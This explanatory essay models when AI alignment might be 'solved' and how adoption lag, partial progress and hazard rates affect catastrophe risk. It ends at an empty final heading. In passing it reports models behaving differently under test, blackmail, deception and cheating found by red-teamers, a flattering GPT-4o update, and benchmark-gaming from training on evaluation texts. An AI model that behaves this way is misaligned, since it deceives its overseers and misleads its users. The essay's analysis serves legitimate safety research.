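# Whether AI alignment arrives as one solution or as many partial measures, and what that means for adoption lag

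## The deadline model of alignment and the place of adoption lag in it

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it could do something else without being noticed. The last part is the hardest to check. Developers can test a system before release and correct the faults they find, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

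Most of the concern is about frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A system that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, and a safety method that researchers developed on it has to work on today's frontier systems.

Such a method protects people only after engineers build it into a real system, check that it works there, and release the result. Every developer at the frontier has to do the same. Adoption lag is the time from when a safety method is found to when it protects the frontier systems that need it.

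Many discussions of AI risk combine these ideas in a deadline model. Let S be the date on which somebody solves alignment, L the adoption lag, and T the date on which dangerous AI arrives, meaning AI capable enough that a misaligned version could do irreversible harm. The outcome is good if

S + L < T

If researchers solve alignment in 2035 and developers need three years to put the solution to use, protection is in place in 2038. That is soon enough if dangerous AI arrives in 2040, but too late if it arrives in 2037. Since nobody knows when alignment will be solved or when dangerous AI will arrive, modellers give each date a probability distribution and calculate the chance that the solution will be in use in time.

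People also reason this way without writing down the formula. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, within four years. It also said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. In the model's terms, that puts S in mid-2027 and T possibly before 2030, which leaves at most a few years for L. A footnote made S harder to reach by requiring that a solution come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Another modeller could count that persuasion as part of L, so the line between S and L is partly a matter of convention.

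A year later Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked roughly 125 alignment researchers whether their field was on track to solve alignment, and they generally thought it was not. Nearly all of them had answered a post on the internet forum LessWrong, so the sample may not represent the field. But the wording of the question, which treats alignment as a problem with an endpoint, shows how familiar that framing had become.

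### A calculation from 2022

In 2022 Apart Research, an AI safety group, put numbers into the deadline model. Fourteen people at a meeting in London had drawn their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for the solution to alignment. Very few had ever thought about when that would come, and the few who gave a date settled on 2037. Apart Research turned this into a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, which gives about a two-in-three chance of a solution between 2027 and 2047.

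For T, the group used a forecast of when a "weak" form of general AI would arrive, taken from Metaculus, an online platform where members of the public predict future events. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must be able to explain how it works, solve the mathematics part of the SAT (the American college admission test) from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other things. None of these abilities is dangerous in itself, so the forecast date is at best a stand-in for T.

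The calculation repeatedly draws one date at random from each curve and records whether the solution came first. The solution came first in 58.73% of the draws. The calculation included no adoption lag, so a solution counted as protection from the day somebody found it.

The group then used the result to discount a second number, the chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe. It averaged the published estimates of 24 people, which ran from 0.00002% to 90%, and got 28.73%. It also assumed a 90% chance that a solution, once found, leads to human flourishing. If F(t) is the chance that somebody has solved alignment by year t, the discounted risk from AGI arriving in that year is

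28.73% × (1 − 0.9 × F(t))

If AGI arrives in 2027, F is about 16% and the risk is about 25%. The risk falls to 16% for arrival in 2037 and 7% for 2047. Averaging over the whole forecast of arrival dates replaces F(t) with 58.73% and gives a risk of about 13.5%, less than half the starting figure.

The inputs are too rough to support firm conclusions, and the group described the bell curve as an illustration. The curve puts about 7% of its probability on years before 2022, when alignment was plainly unsolved, and none on the possibility that nobody ever solves it. The group also acknowledged that many estimates of catastrophe already allow for some safety research. Applying the discount to those estimates counts the same research twice.

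A commenter made the more basic objection that drawing the two dates separately treats them as independent, which they probably are not. AI may help researchers align later AI, which would tie the solution date to general progress in AI. Advances in alignment may also speed up the arrival of AGI, and an AI takeover would leave people less able to find a solution. The group agreed, but replied that the calculation served only to show that such a probability could be worked out once somebody had modelled these links, and promised to go deeper in later work.

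Forecasters who judged the order of events directly were much gloomier. According to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay submitted to a contest on the platform, the community in April 2022 gave only a 10% chance that the control problem would count as solved before the first AGI. (The control problem includes alignment and also methods that restrict what an AI can do.) The community's median date for that AGI was 2037, the very year on which Apart Research had centred its solution. Two independent dates with the same median would give a chance of about 50%, so these forecasters must have expected the solution to come much later than AGI, or never. Around September 2024 the community's figure for a solution before weak general AI was 1%, as listed beside a question by Haifisch, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*

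The arrival date has been just as unstable. The Decoder reported that the forecast for weak general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. In October 2026, the median on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. The bell curve from 2022 gives about a one-in-six chance that an alignment solution arrives by then, and roughly nine-tenths of that chance lies in years that have already passed without one.

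### Adding the lag

The effect of a lag on this calculation is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose S follows a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, as before, and T follows an independent one centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of eight years. With no lag, the probability that the solution comes first is about 59%. A three-year lag moves the centre of S + L to 2040, the same as T's, and lowers the probability to 50%. The right-hand column of the table gives the results with both standard deviations halved.

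| Adoption lag | Chance of success, wide curves | Chance of success, narrow curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 68% |
| 6 months | 58% | 65% |
| 18 months | 55% | 59% |
| 3 years | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 44% | 38% |
| 10 years | 29% | 14% |

In this model the lag matters only when T falls between S and S + L, meaning that dangerous AI arrives after alignment is solved but before the solution is in use everywhere. If it arrives earlier, faster adoption would not have helped, and if it arrives later, the lag did no harm. With the wide curves and a three-year lag, T falls between S and S + L about 9% of the time.

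With the narrow curves, a three-year lag lowers the chance of success by 18 percentage points instead of 9, because the two dates are closer together. Dependence between the dates can also make a lag more harmful. If S and T in the first illustration have a correlation of 0.5, so that an early solution tends to go with early danger, the chance of success without a lag rises to 63%, but a three-year lag still reduces it to 50%. The commenter's objection therefore applies to adoption as well as research.

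The formula depends only on the sum S + L, so adopting a solution one year faster has the same effect as finding it one year sooner. With the wide curves, either is worth about three percentage points.

Planners can also use the model to work out when they need a solution. The wide curve for T gives a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives before late 2029. To be 90% sure of having protection in place first, planners would need it by that date. With a three-year lag, they would need the solution by late 2026, more than thirteen years before the central estimate for T.

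In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) estimated the lag, meaning the time needed to implement, test and deploy the best current idea, at most about 18 months and probably under six. The estimate drew on software engineering, where a competent team that spends longer than 18 months on a complicated project has usually run into an unsolved research problem. johnswentworth concluded that if AGI is further away than the lag, its arrival date should hardly affect what alignment researchers work on. A commenter asked whether people who expect AGI soon should therefore prioritize shortening the lag. johnswentworth replied that arrival dates do matter on that scale, but that most forecasters were confident AGI was more than 18 months away.

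The estimate is a judgement about software projects in general, and it covers one capable team, not every developer at the frontier. It also depends on the idea being finished when the engineers receive it. If they hit an unsolved research problem halfway, S is too early in the model, and the delay that looks like slow adoption is time spent finishing the research.

### Why modellers simplify, and what they assume

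There are good reasons to start with a model this crude. It needs only three quantities, all in years, and people can at least try to forecast each one. Apart Research made its calculation partly because people in the field constantly discussed when AGI would arrive but hardly ever when safety would. More detailed models need inputs that are harder to get. Some use a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet, which falls as safety knowledge grows. But as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) concedes, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

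A single deadline is also the right picture if the first serious failure cannot be corrected. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, for most of the 2010s many people working with AI saw alignment as a problem that humanity might have to solve on the first try or face extinction. On that view, it matters little how far research had come a year before the deadline. This expectation has weakened because developers have released gradually stronger models and learned from each, but it has not disappeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, still fears that there is too little time for trial and error before AGI. Several more hopeful researchers told Transformer that the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still to come.

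Some research may pay off only when it is finished. *A note about differential technological development* imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 form four lines of thought that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is "a death sentence", even if it gets all 900 of the parallel years done. An adoption lag of more than a year would be just as fatal. One reader found this convincing, provided that success means a comprehensive theory of alignment. A less rigorous approach that is good enough for systems up to some level of capability might be ready far sooner, and people could use the systems it makes safe to work on aligning the next level.

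The inequality S + L < T assumes that the solution arrives on a single date, is complete, works in every use, and is followed by a single adoption lag.

Even with its four-year target, OpenAI planned to align superintelligence in repeated steps and did not describe work that would end on a particular day. It would first build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to carry out those steps. If each step makes some systems safer, S is a series of dates, and the measures that arrive before the last date will already have lowered the risk.

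Completeness means that no danger remains once the solution is in use and none returns as systems improve, so alignment would have to be solved only once. The 90% in the 2022 calculation is the chance that a whole solution turns out well, not an allowance for incomplete solutions. The formula has no term for a method that removes half of the danger.

The model also uses one S for everything AI does. A training method might keep a chatbot honest with customers but fail in an agent that works unsupervised for days on a company's software. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as jagged, because the systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect safety to be more even.

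Even if alignment arrived as one finished solution, adoption lag would vary between developers. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. Each has its own engineers, customers and release schedule, so the solution would reach their systems on different dates, and the slowest developer with a dangerous system could matter more than the average. If improvements keep arriving, the lag becomes a continuing gap between the safety methods researchers have and the ones frontier systems use, rather than a single wait.

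## What would count as solving alignment

A modeller who wants to date the solution to alignment has to decide what event the date refers to. "Solved or not" combines three separate questions: whether the knowledge arrives suddenly or gradually, whether a method removes a risk or only lowers it, and whether it works for everything an AI system does or only in one domain.

Aviation became safe gradually, with no single year in which the problem was solved. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold.

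Disconnecting a system from the internet removes the risk that it will send stolen files over the internet, while a monitor that catches nine out of ten attempts only lowers that risk. Whether a measure removes a risk or only lowers it doesn't depend on how quickly anyone thought of the measure.

A method that works in only one domain, such as software that checks an AI system's mathematical proofs, can still be valuable. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes that developers reserve expensive, specially designed agents for the under 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If these agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and handle 1% of the work, the total cost rises by only 9%. The saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks in advance.

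A sudden discovery can also solve only part of alignment. In 2019 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether anyone would ever get AI to understand human values. The leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, for example by playing millions of games of Go against themselves, and it was unclear how to teach them values. Developers then turned to training on vast quantities of human text. The publication Transformer reports that the resulting models absorbed an understanding of human values, although nobody had designed the training as a safety measure. But a model that understands honesty can still deceive, and researchers trying to provoke bad behaviour in these models have found blackmail, deception and cheating.

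### How much safety a given capability needs

The safety tax is the effort put into keeping a technology safe, as a proportion of the effort put into making it more powerful. A safety tax function describes how the required safety effort changes as the technology becomes more powerful. It can represent a problem that is solved once or one that never ends.

The simplest version is a graph with the technology's capability, C, on the horizontal axis and the total safety investment needed to avert the danger at that capability, R(C), on the vertical axis.

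For a once-and-done problem, the curve rises while people look for a solution and then flattens. Error-correcting codes, for example, add a few extra digits to a message so that the receiver can repair any that arrive garbled. Once engineers knew how to do this, they could apply it wherever signals were unreliable. Fire-resistant materials also fit this pattern, since they protect much taller buildings than their inventors had in mind.

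For an ongoing problem, the curve keeps rising. In computer security, for example, new kinds of software and hardware give attackers new ways in, so defenders never finish.

The two axes are easier to compare if both use the same unit, such as the researcher-years needed to reach each level. The tax is then R(C) divided by C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 1,000 researcher-years spent on capability require 100 on safety. After that, a once-and-done problem needs no more safety work, an ongoing problem needs another researcher-year on safety for every ten on capability, and a mixed problem needs one for every fifty.

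| Researcher-years on capability | Safety work needed, once-and-done | Safety work needed, mixed | Safety work needed, ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 280 (2.8%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| 100,000 | 100 (0.1%) | 2,080 (2.1%) | 10,000 (10%) |

Most real problems are probably mixed. Error-correcting codes make every message slightly longer, and that overhead never goes away. Many individual security flaws have clean fixes, even though computer security as a whole does not.

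Investment in a technology can grow by several orders of magnitude, so it helps to put both axes on logarithmic scales, where every constant tax becomes a diagonal line. One can also plot the tax itself against capability. This curve usually peaks in the middle. A weak technology needs little protection because it can do little damage, and a mature one needs only the routine use of known methods. In between, developers have to pay for the research as well as for applying its results.

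Whether competing developers can agree to pay the tax probably depends most on how high it peaks. Hardly anyone would object to a tax that never went above 0.1%, but if safety needed a thousand times as much investment as capability for a period, developers would have to cooperate to an extraordinary degree. A peak is harder to prepare for if it comes suddenly, and the investment is harder to sustain if the peak lasts a long time.

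The deadline model assumes a once-and-done curve, and its solution date S is the day safety research reaches the flat part. If alignment is an ongoing problem, the curve never flattens, so S does not exist.

More investment in safety usually lowers the risk further, so the amount of safety work required at each level of capability depends on how much risk is acceptable, rather than being the single amount assumed so far. Each tolerance for risk has its own curve on the graph, and together the curves look like the contour lines on a map. At 10,000 researcher-years of capability, for instance, 300 researcher-years of safety work might bring the chance of catastrophe down to 10%, 1,000 might bring it to 1%, and 3,000 to 0.1%. Planners can use the graph to find the work they must fund to reach a risk they will accept, or the risk that remains after the work they expect people to fund.

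The contours are close together when people understand a danger well, because a second or third safeguard then lowers the risk cheaply. They are far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI, because much of the extra spending then guards against the possibility that alignment is harder than it looks.

### Carlsmith's definition and the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives an unusually precise definition. It starts from loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet with humans sidelined or dead. People solve the alignment problem if they meet four conditions:

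- Safety: they avoid losing control.
- Benefits: they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- Creation: they build superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: they become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

In Carlsmith's terms, people avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents without losing control but can safely use them only in limited ways, perhaps for mathematical research or in very restrictive environments. In both cases, people could still get most of the benefits of superintelligent agents by other means, such as using large numbers of fast AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people.

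This definition is demanding, but Carlsmith deliberately leaves out several stricter standards. The methods need not work on the most powerful AI that could ever exist, or let a developer who uses them keep pace with a reckless competitor. Safety need not last forever, or even through the first few decades. The AI systems need not fully share human values, and their safety can come partly from limits on what they are able to do. One developer could therefore solve alignment while another developer's rogue system was already loose. Carlsmith accepts this because the successful developer would at least have safe, superintelligent help with whatever came next.

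The definition fits badly with the deadline model. It includes creating superintelligent agents, so nobody can meet it before such agents exist. Such agents are surely capable of irreversible harm, so dangerous AI will have arrived by then, and S + L < T can never hold. For the deadline model to work, "solved" must mean something weaker, such as knowing a method that would work, and developers may struggle to confirm that they know one before trying it.

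Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* offers a simple model that does not depend on a date when alignment is solved. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation helps the developer locate the frontier and the range, and capability restraint keeps the developer from building or deploying systems beyond the range in the meantime.

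As Carlsmith notes, safe deployment is a matter of degree, but the model works for any standard of safety, such as a given probability of failure. Suppose, using the invented numbers above, that a developer has done 280 researcher-years of safety work. If alignment is once-and-done, the developer's safety range has no upper limit. The range ends at 10,000 researcher-years of capability if the problem is mixed, and at 2,800 if it is ongoing. A stricter standard would shorten the last two ranges, and could mean that the developer in the once-and-done case had not finished the safety work.

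"Alignment is solved" is therefore an incomplete claim unless it specifies the level of capability it covers and the standard of risk it meets. People who leave these out can disagree without noticing why. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Compared with his old estimate, most of the problem is gone. But a month earlier Russell had said that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the levels of risk people accept from nuclear reactors, and a 5% risk is far from meeting that standard.

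### Objections to calling alignment solvable

Some critics think "solving alignment" is the wrong way to describe the goal, like asking before the first flight to the moon whether engineers will solve the rocket alignment problem before launch. People want to know whether the rocket will get there. For AI, the matching question might be what share of the resources under AI control ends up serving human purposes, from none to all. This is a better measure of success than a yes or no, but it doesn't help engineers decide whether a particular rocket is ready. For that, they still need some idea of what they must know before launch.

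*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to parenting, marriage, geopolitics and running an economy. Central banks intervene continually because no country has found a permanent cure for recessions, and couples renegotiate their marriages as they change. People and AI systems will change too. It is also unclear whose wishes should count, because users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because training on users' approval had helped make it too flattering.

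Much of this objection concerns the choice of goals for AI systems. A car's steering works the same way when the driver changes destination. Similarly, a method that made AI systems reliably follow the intentions of developers and users, even as those intentions changed, would solve a real technical problem, though it would not make the political disagreements any easier to resolve.

The comparison with steering is imperfect because an AI system might change what its users want, while a car doesn't change where its driver wants to go. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for the way AI systems' actions can alter the preferences and values by which people later judge them. A system could then satisfy its users partly by changing what satisfies them, and a method for following intentions would have to prevent this.

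Großmann also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, even with a fixed target. Theorists have shown that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive program, whether it has a given non-trivial property, and recent work extends such results to alignment. A finite number of tests also cannot certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. These gaps matter because AI systems perform so many tasks. At a billion tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures daily.

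These theorems do not rule out proving that a particular AI is aligned. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that no method can test every possible AI, but points out that some AIs are provably aligned and that developers could aim to build those. Similarly, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that counts to ten and then exits clearly will. The paper suggests starting with AI models that are guaranteed to halt, which would make it possible to check whether they are aligned. Großmann also describes the theorems as worst-case results and grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. A larger obstacle may be that a proof requires an exact statement of the property to be proven, and nobody has one for "what the user intends".

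Another objection is that people and machines may never stop developing new ways of thinking, and each could bring dangers that nobody can study properly until it exists or is about to. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have worked out how to manage the internet. On this view, no textbook could settle in advance how to become more intelligent safely, and alignment is a field of study like mathematics, which will never be complete. On the same view, making one particular system that is somewhat smarter than today's and acceptable to build is still a finite problem. Each extension of the safety range is achievable, but there is always another to make. The objection therefore counts against achieving safety at every possible level of capability, which Carlsmith's definition does not require.

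People expect alignment work to be unending for different reasons. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as an iterative process between people and machines, with subproblems such as modelling values and evaluating the result. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* predicts that AI safety, like computer security, will need several layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns most about AI research that runs without people, with each generation of systems building a more capable one. It calls managing this a wicked problem because the requirements are hard to define, every attempted solution changes the problem, and nobody can fully test a safeguard beforehand. It also acknowledges that researchers have made progress on controlling individual systems, so its warning is about this way of developing AI.

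### What a real solution might look like

*What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, a 2022 essay, describes two ways to keep all future AI systems aligned. Alignment research could stay permanently ahead of capabilities, with new methods ready for each generation of systems. Or researchers could find a comprehensive solution that works at every scale, and then get everyone to use it. The essay's default is to keep developing new methods until someone finds a comprehensive solution, and it leaves open whether either approach is possible.

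The comprehensive solution would have four parts. The first is a formal theory that defines alignment precisely enough for a computer to check statements about it. The second is a fair and legitimate process for establishing what people value, which would have to allow for those values changing. The third is a set of training techniques that produce fully aligned systems, and the fourth is a set of tools to prove that a given system is fully aligned. Such a proof would be enormous. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the statement to prove would fill at least 175 gigabytes and cover around 10^10,000 possible inputs.

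The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is pursuing a general method that does not require complete proof. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* contrasts this aim with the iterative approach of many practitioners, whose methods could foreseeably fail on more intelligent systems. ARC wants to watch a model during training, identify the structure that training adds, and use it to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

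Such a method would matter because ordinary tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in ten million, a million random tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. ARC's estimates would come from the model's workings and would not require anyone to have seen it fail. ARC already has an algorithm that predicts the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does, on average across random settings of the network. The harder step is to identify the structure in a network and use it, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

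Even complete success would not settle how much risk is acceptable, since the plan is to train until the estimated chance of catastrophe is "acceptably small". Success also requires deciding what to align systems to, a question that a researcher at ARC calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

A solution might also take the form of an AI system. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a corrigible system, one that accepts correction, would want to build successors that match its overseer's preferences better than it does. The first such system could have imperfect values, as long as they were close enough for each generation to improve on the last, and people would not need a theory covering every future AI. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano's argument and disputes it, arguing that engineers will fix the faults they can detect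 and then have nothing left to learn from. It compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm ten years later.

If Christiano is right, the objection from marriage and geopolitics is much weaker. A commenter on the category-mistake essay argued that an automated system that was good at managing, maintaining and negotiating would itself be a solution to problems that need constant management. The work would never end, but AI systems would do most of it, and people might need to put in little continuing effort. Alignment would then count as a once-and-done problem, because the definition allows for a small amount of continuing effort.

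### Which parts could stay solved

Understanding human values is the best candidate for a part of alignment that needs solving only once and is already nearly solved. Developers train on human text anyway, so models learn to understand these values with almost no extra work, and there is no obvious reason why more capable models would lose that understanding. A future training method that relied much less on human text could make this uncertain again.

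Mathematical results should also last, although applying them may take continuing work. ARC still learns something new each time it extends its estimation methods to another type of network. Some infrastructure also needs to be built only once. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives the example of digitally signed software updates. Without them, developers could not deliver repairs, so better ways of finding security flaws would be of little use.

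Defending AI systems against attackers looks like ongoing work, because attackers respond to each new safeguard. Großmann cites a finding that classifiers meant to spot malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input perform little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context. Safety testers who publish their methods may also have to keep inventing new ones. Großmann describes an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that such training can make a model look safer than it is. The question of what AI systems should do will also stay open as long as people keep changing their minds.

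The hardest part to classify is getting a system to pursue what people intend when it could do something else without being noticed. If ARC's method or something like it works, the required investment could level off, because developers could use the same basic technique to estimate hidden failures in each new model. If developers have to rely on finding bad behaviour and training it away, the investment will probably keep rising as models get better at hiding what they do.

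## Safety progress as a growing stock of protection

Nobody knows whether the investment that alignment requires will level off, but modellers can count partial progress without knowing. They use the hazard rate, the current risk of catastrophe per unit of time. If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe during that year is

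1 − e^(−H)

or 11.3%. This is slightly less than 12% because the later months matter only if no catastrophe has already happened. H can be greater than 1, although a probability cannot. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for example, gives a probability of 75%.

Safety knowledge lowers the hazard, and modellers can represent it as a stock of protection, S, that multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). From here on, S means this stock, not the date of a solution. When S is zero, people have no protection. Each increase in S of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the remaining hazard.

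A solution that arrives all at once is the special case in which S jumps from zero to infinity, so the hazard drops to zero on one date. The deadline model also assumes that there is no danger until dangerous AI arrives, and that catastrophe then follows at once unless the solution is already in use. If the hazard instead builds up over months or years, a late solution still prevents part of the risk.

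Gradual progress can reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as a complete solution. Suppose the hazard is 1% a month and a complete solution comes into use after about 17 months. The cumulative hazard H is then 0.17, and the probability of catastrophe is 16%. If instead no complete solution ever comes but steady progress halves the hazard every 12 months, the hazard never reaches zero, but its sum over all future months is also 0.17. The probability of catastrophe is therefore again 16%.

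This works only if progress stays steady. If each halving takes twice as long as the last, each new stage has half the hazard but lasts twice as long, so every stage adds the same amount to H and catastrophe is eventually certain. Catastrophe is also eventually certain if S stops growing while some hazard remains. Developers also keep building more dangerous systems, so the hazard falls only while S grows faster than the logarithm of the hazard those systems would pose without protection.

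### Having a model and building a stronger one

The economist Li Gan works this idea out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Capability, F, runs from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

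The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger from having a model of capability F in use. The longer the model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. This danger depends on how much capability developers add, so the formula multiplies k(F) by the rate at which they add it, dF/dt, to get a monthly figure.

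If developers halve their pace, people live with each level of AI for twice as long and accumulate twice as much state hazard. The monthly step hazard halves but lasts twice as long, so its total stays the same. Slowing down therefore raises the total risk unless safety researchers make use of the extra time. An early pause can be an exception, because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers then pass through the more dangerous levels faster.

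In the paper's scenario, AI goes from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Safety research receives 5% of the computing power and adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Half of this progress needs no dedicated computing power, because developers also learn by studying their deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the share that safety research receives. If developers gave safety research all their computing power, twenty times the usual share, S would grow only 2.74 times as fast.

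The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group, which forecasts AI development, offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. It also guessed that the risk would fall to about 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

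Gan derived the 8.3% less directly, by treating the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual rate. H has to fall from 1.386 to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018 to H, so a year of research must cut the later hazard to 0.493, about 36% of its original value. Adding 0.086 to S each month does this, because e^(−12 × 0.086) is 0.36. The AI Futures Project never said that a year's pause would have this effect, so the 8.3% is an assumption. The paper also cites lower estimates of the danger. The group Samotsvety Forecasting puts the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

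In the scenario, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.20, a rate that would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted one month. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. By the end, S has reached 1.55, so safety research has cut the final hazard by 79%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 75%. With no safety knowledge, it would have been 99.6%.

This much protection seems to achieve little because of how hazard converts into probability. The table starts from the unprotected path and repeatedly halves its cumulative hazard.

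| Number of halvings | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 2.75 | 94% |
| 2 | 1.37 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 16% |

In this model every halving takes the same amount of research, but the first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points and the third by 25. People who judged safety research only by this probability might give up on the research just before it lowered it substantially.

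### How a ceiling on hazard brings back a threshold

The stock of protection, S, can keep growing forever, but a regulator still has to decide when a system is safe enough. One option in the AI Futures Project proposal is to limit each company's risk, for example to a 1% existential risk per month. In Gan's scenario, the limit is 4.92% per month for three companies combined, or about 1.6% each.

Just before F reaches 1, the state hazard without any protection is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Since the step hazard can only add to this, the developer needs at least enough protection to satisfy

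2.82 · e^(−S) ≤ 0.0492

S must therefore be at least ln 57, or 4.05, which is 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, S grows by 0.236 a month, so one halving takes 2.9 months and the developer needs at least 17.2 months of learning. In practice it would take longer, because the developer also needs computing power to reach F = 1.

The ceiling brings back a threshold for calling alignment "solved", but the amount of protection needed to reach it depends on capability. The next table applies the scenario's formulas at five levels, counting only state hazard.

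| Capability F | Unprotected state hazard per month | Halvings needed | Minimum months of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 2.82 | 5.8 | 17.2 |

In Carlsmith's terms, a developer with two halvings of protection has a safety range that ends about halfway up the scale. At full speed, AI moves through the upper half of the scale in less than three months. In that time, the required protection rises by almost four halvings, but the fastest possible research adds only one. Most of the protection must therefore be in place before the systems that need it are built.

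Halving the ceiling adds 0.69 to the required S and 2.9 months to the minimum learning time. A ceiling of zero would require an infinite S, which is the complete solution in the deadline model.

A time limit can make the risk ceiling impossible to meet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows a delay of 12 months, representing the lead over a rival, so development may take up to 30 months in total. The required 17.2 months of learning fit within that limit. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, learning takes more than 30 months and no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the time limit.

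The paper also describes a policy that does keep both, as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the original development path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can be used to build protection. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Between 57% and 69%, it is an open question whether any policy would work.

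Staying below the ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. Slowing development to enforce the ceiling can also increase the total risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed and the risk at full speed is still 75%, the slowdown raises the risk to 95%, because people spend many more months with dangerous systems.

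The scenario also assumes that the danger ends when F reaches 1, perhaps because AI systems that are still under control can then help align their successors. This amounts to assuming a discrete solution. Suppose instead that the hazard was at the ceiling when F reached 1 and then fell by 8.3% a month. The months after that point would add 0.57 to H, so people who had survived until then would face a further 44% chance of catastrophe.

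### When to spend on safety

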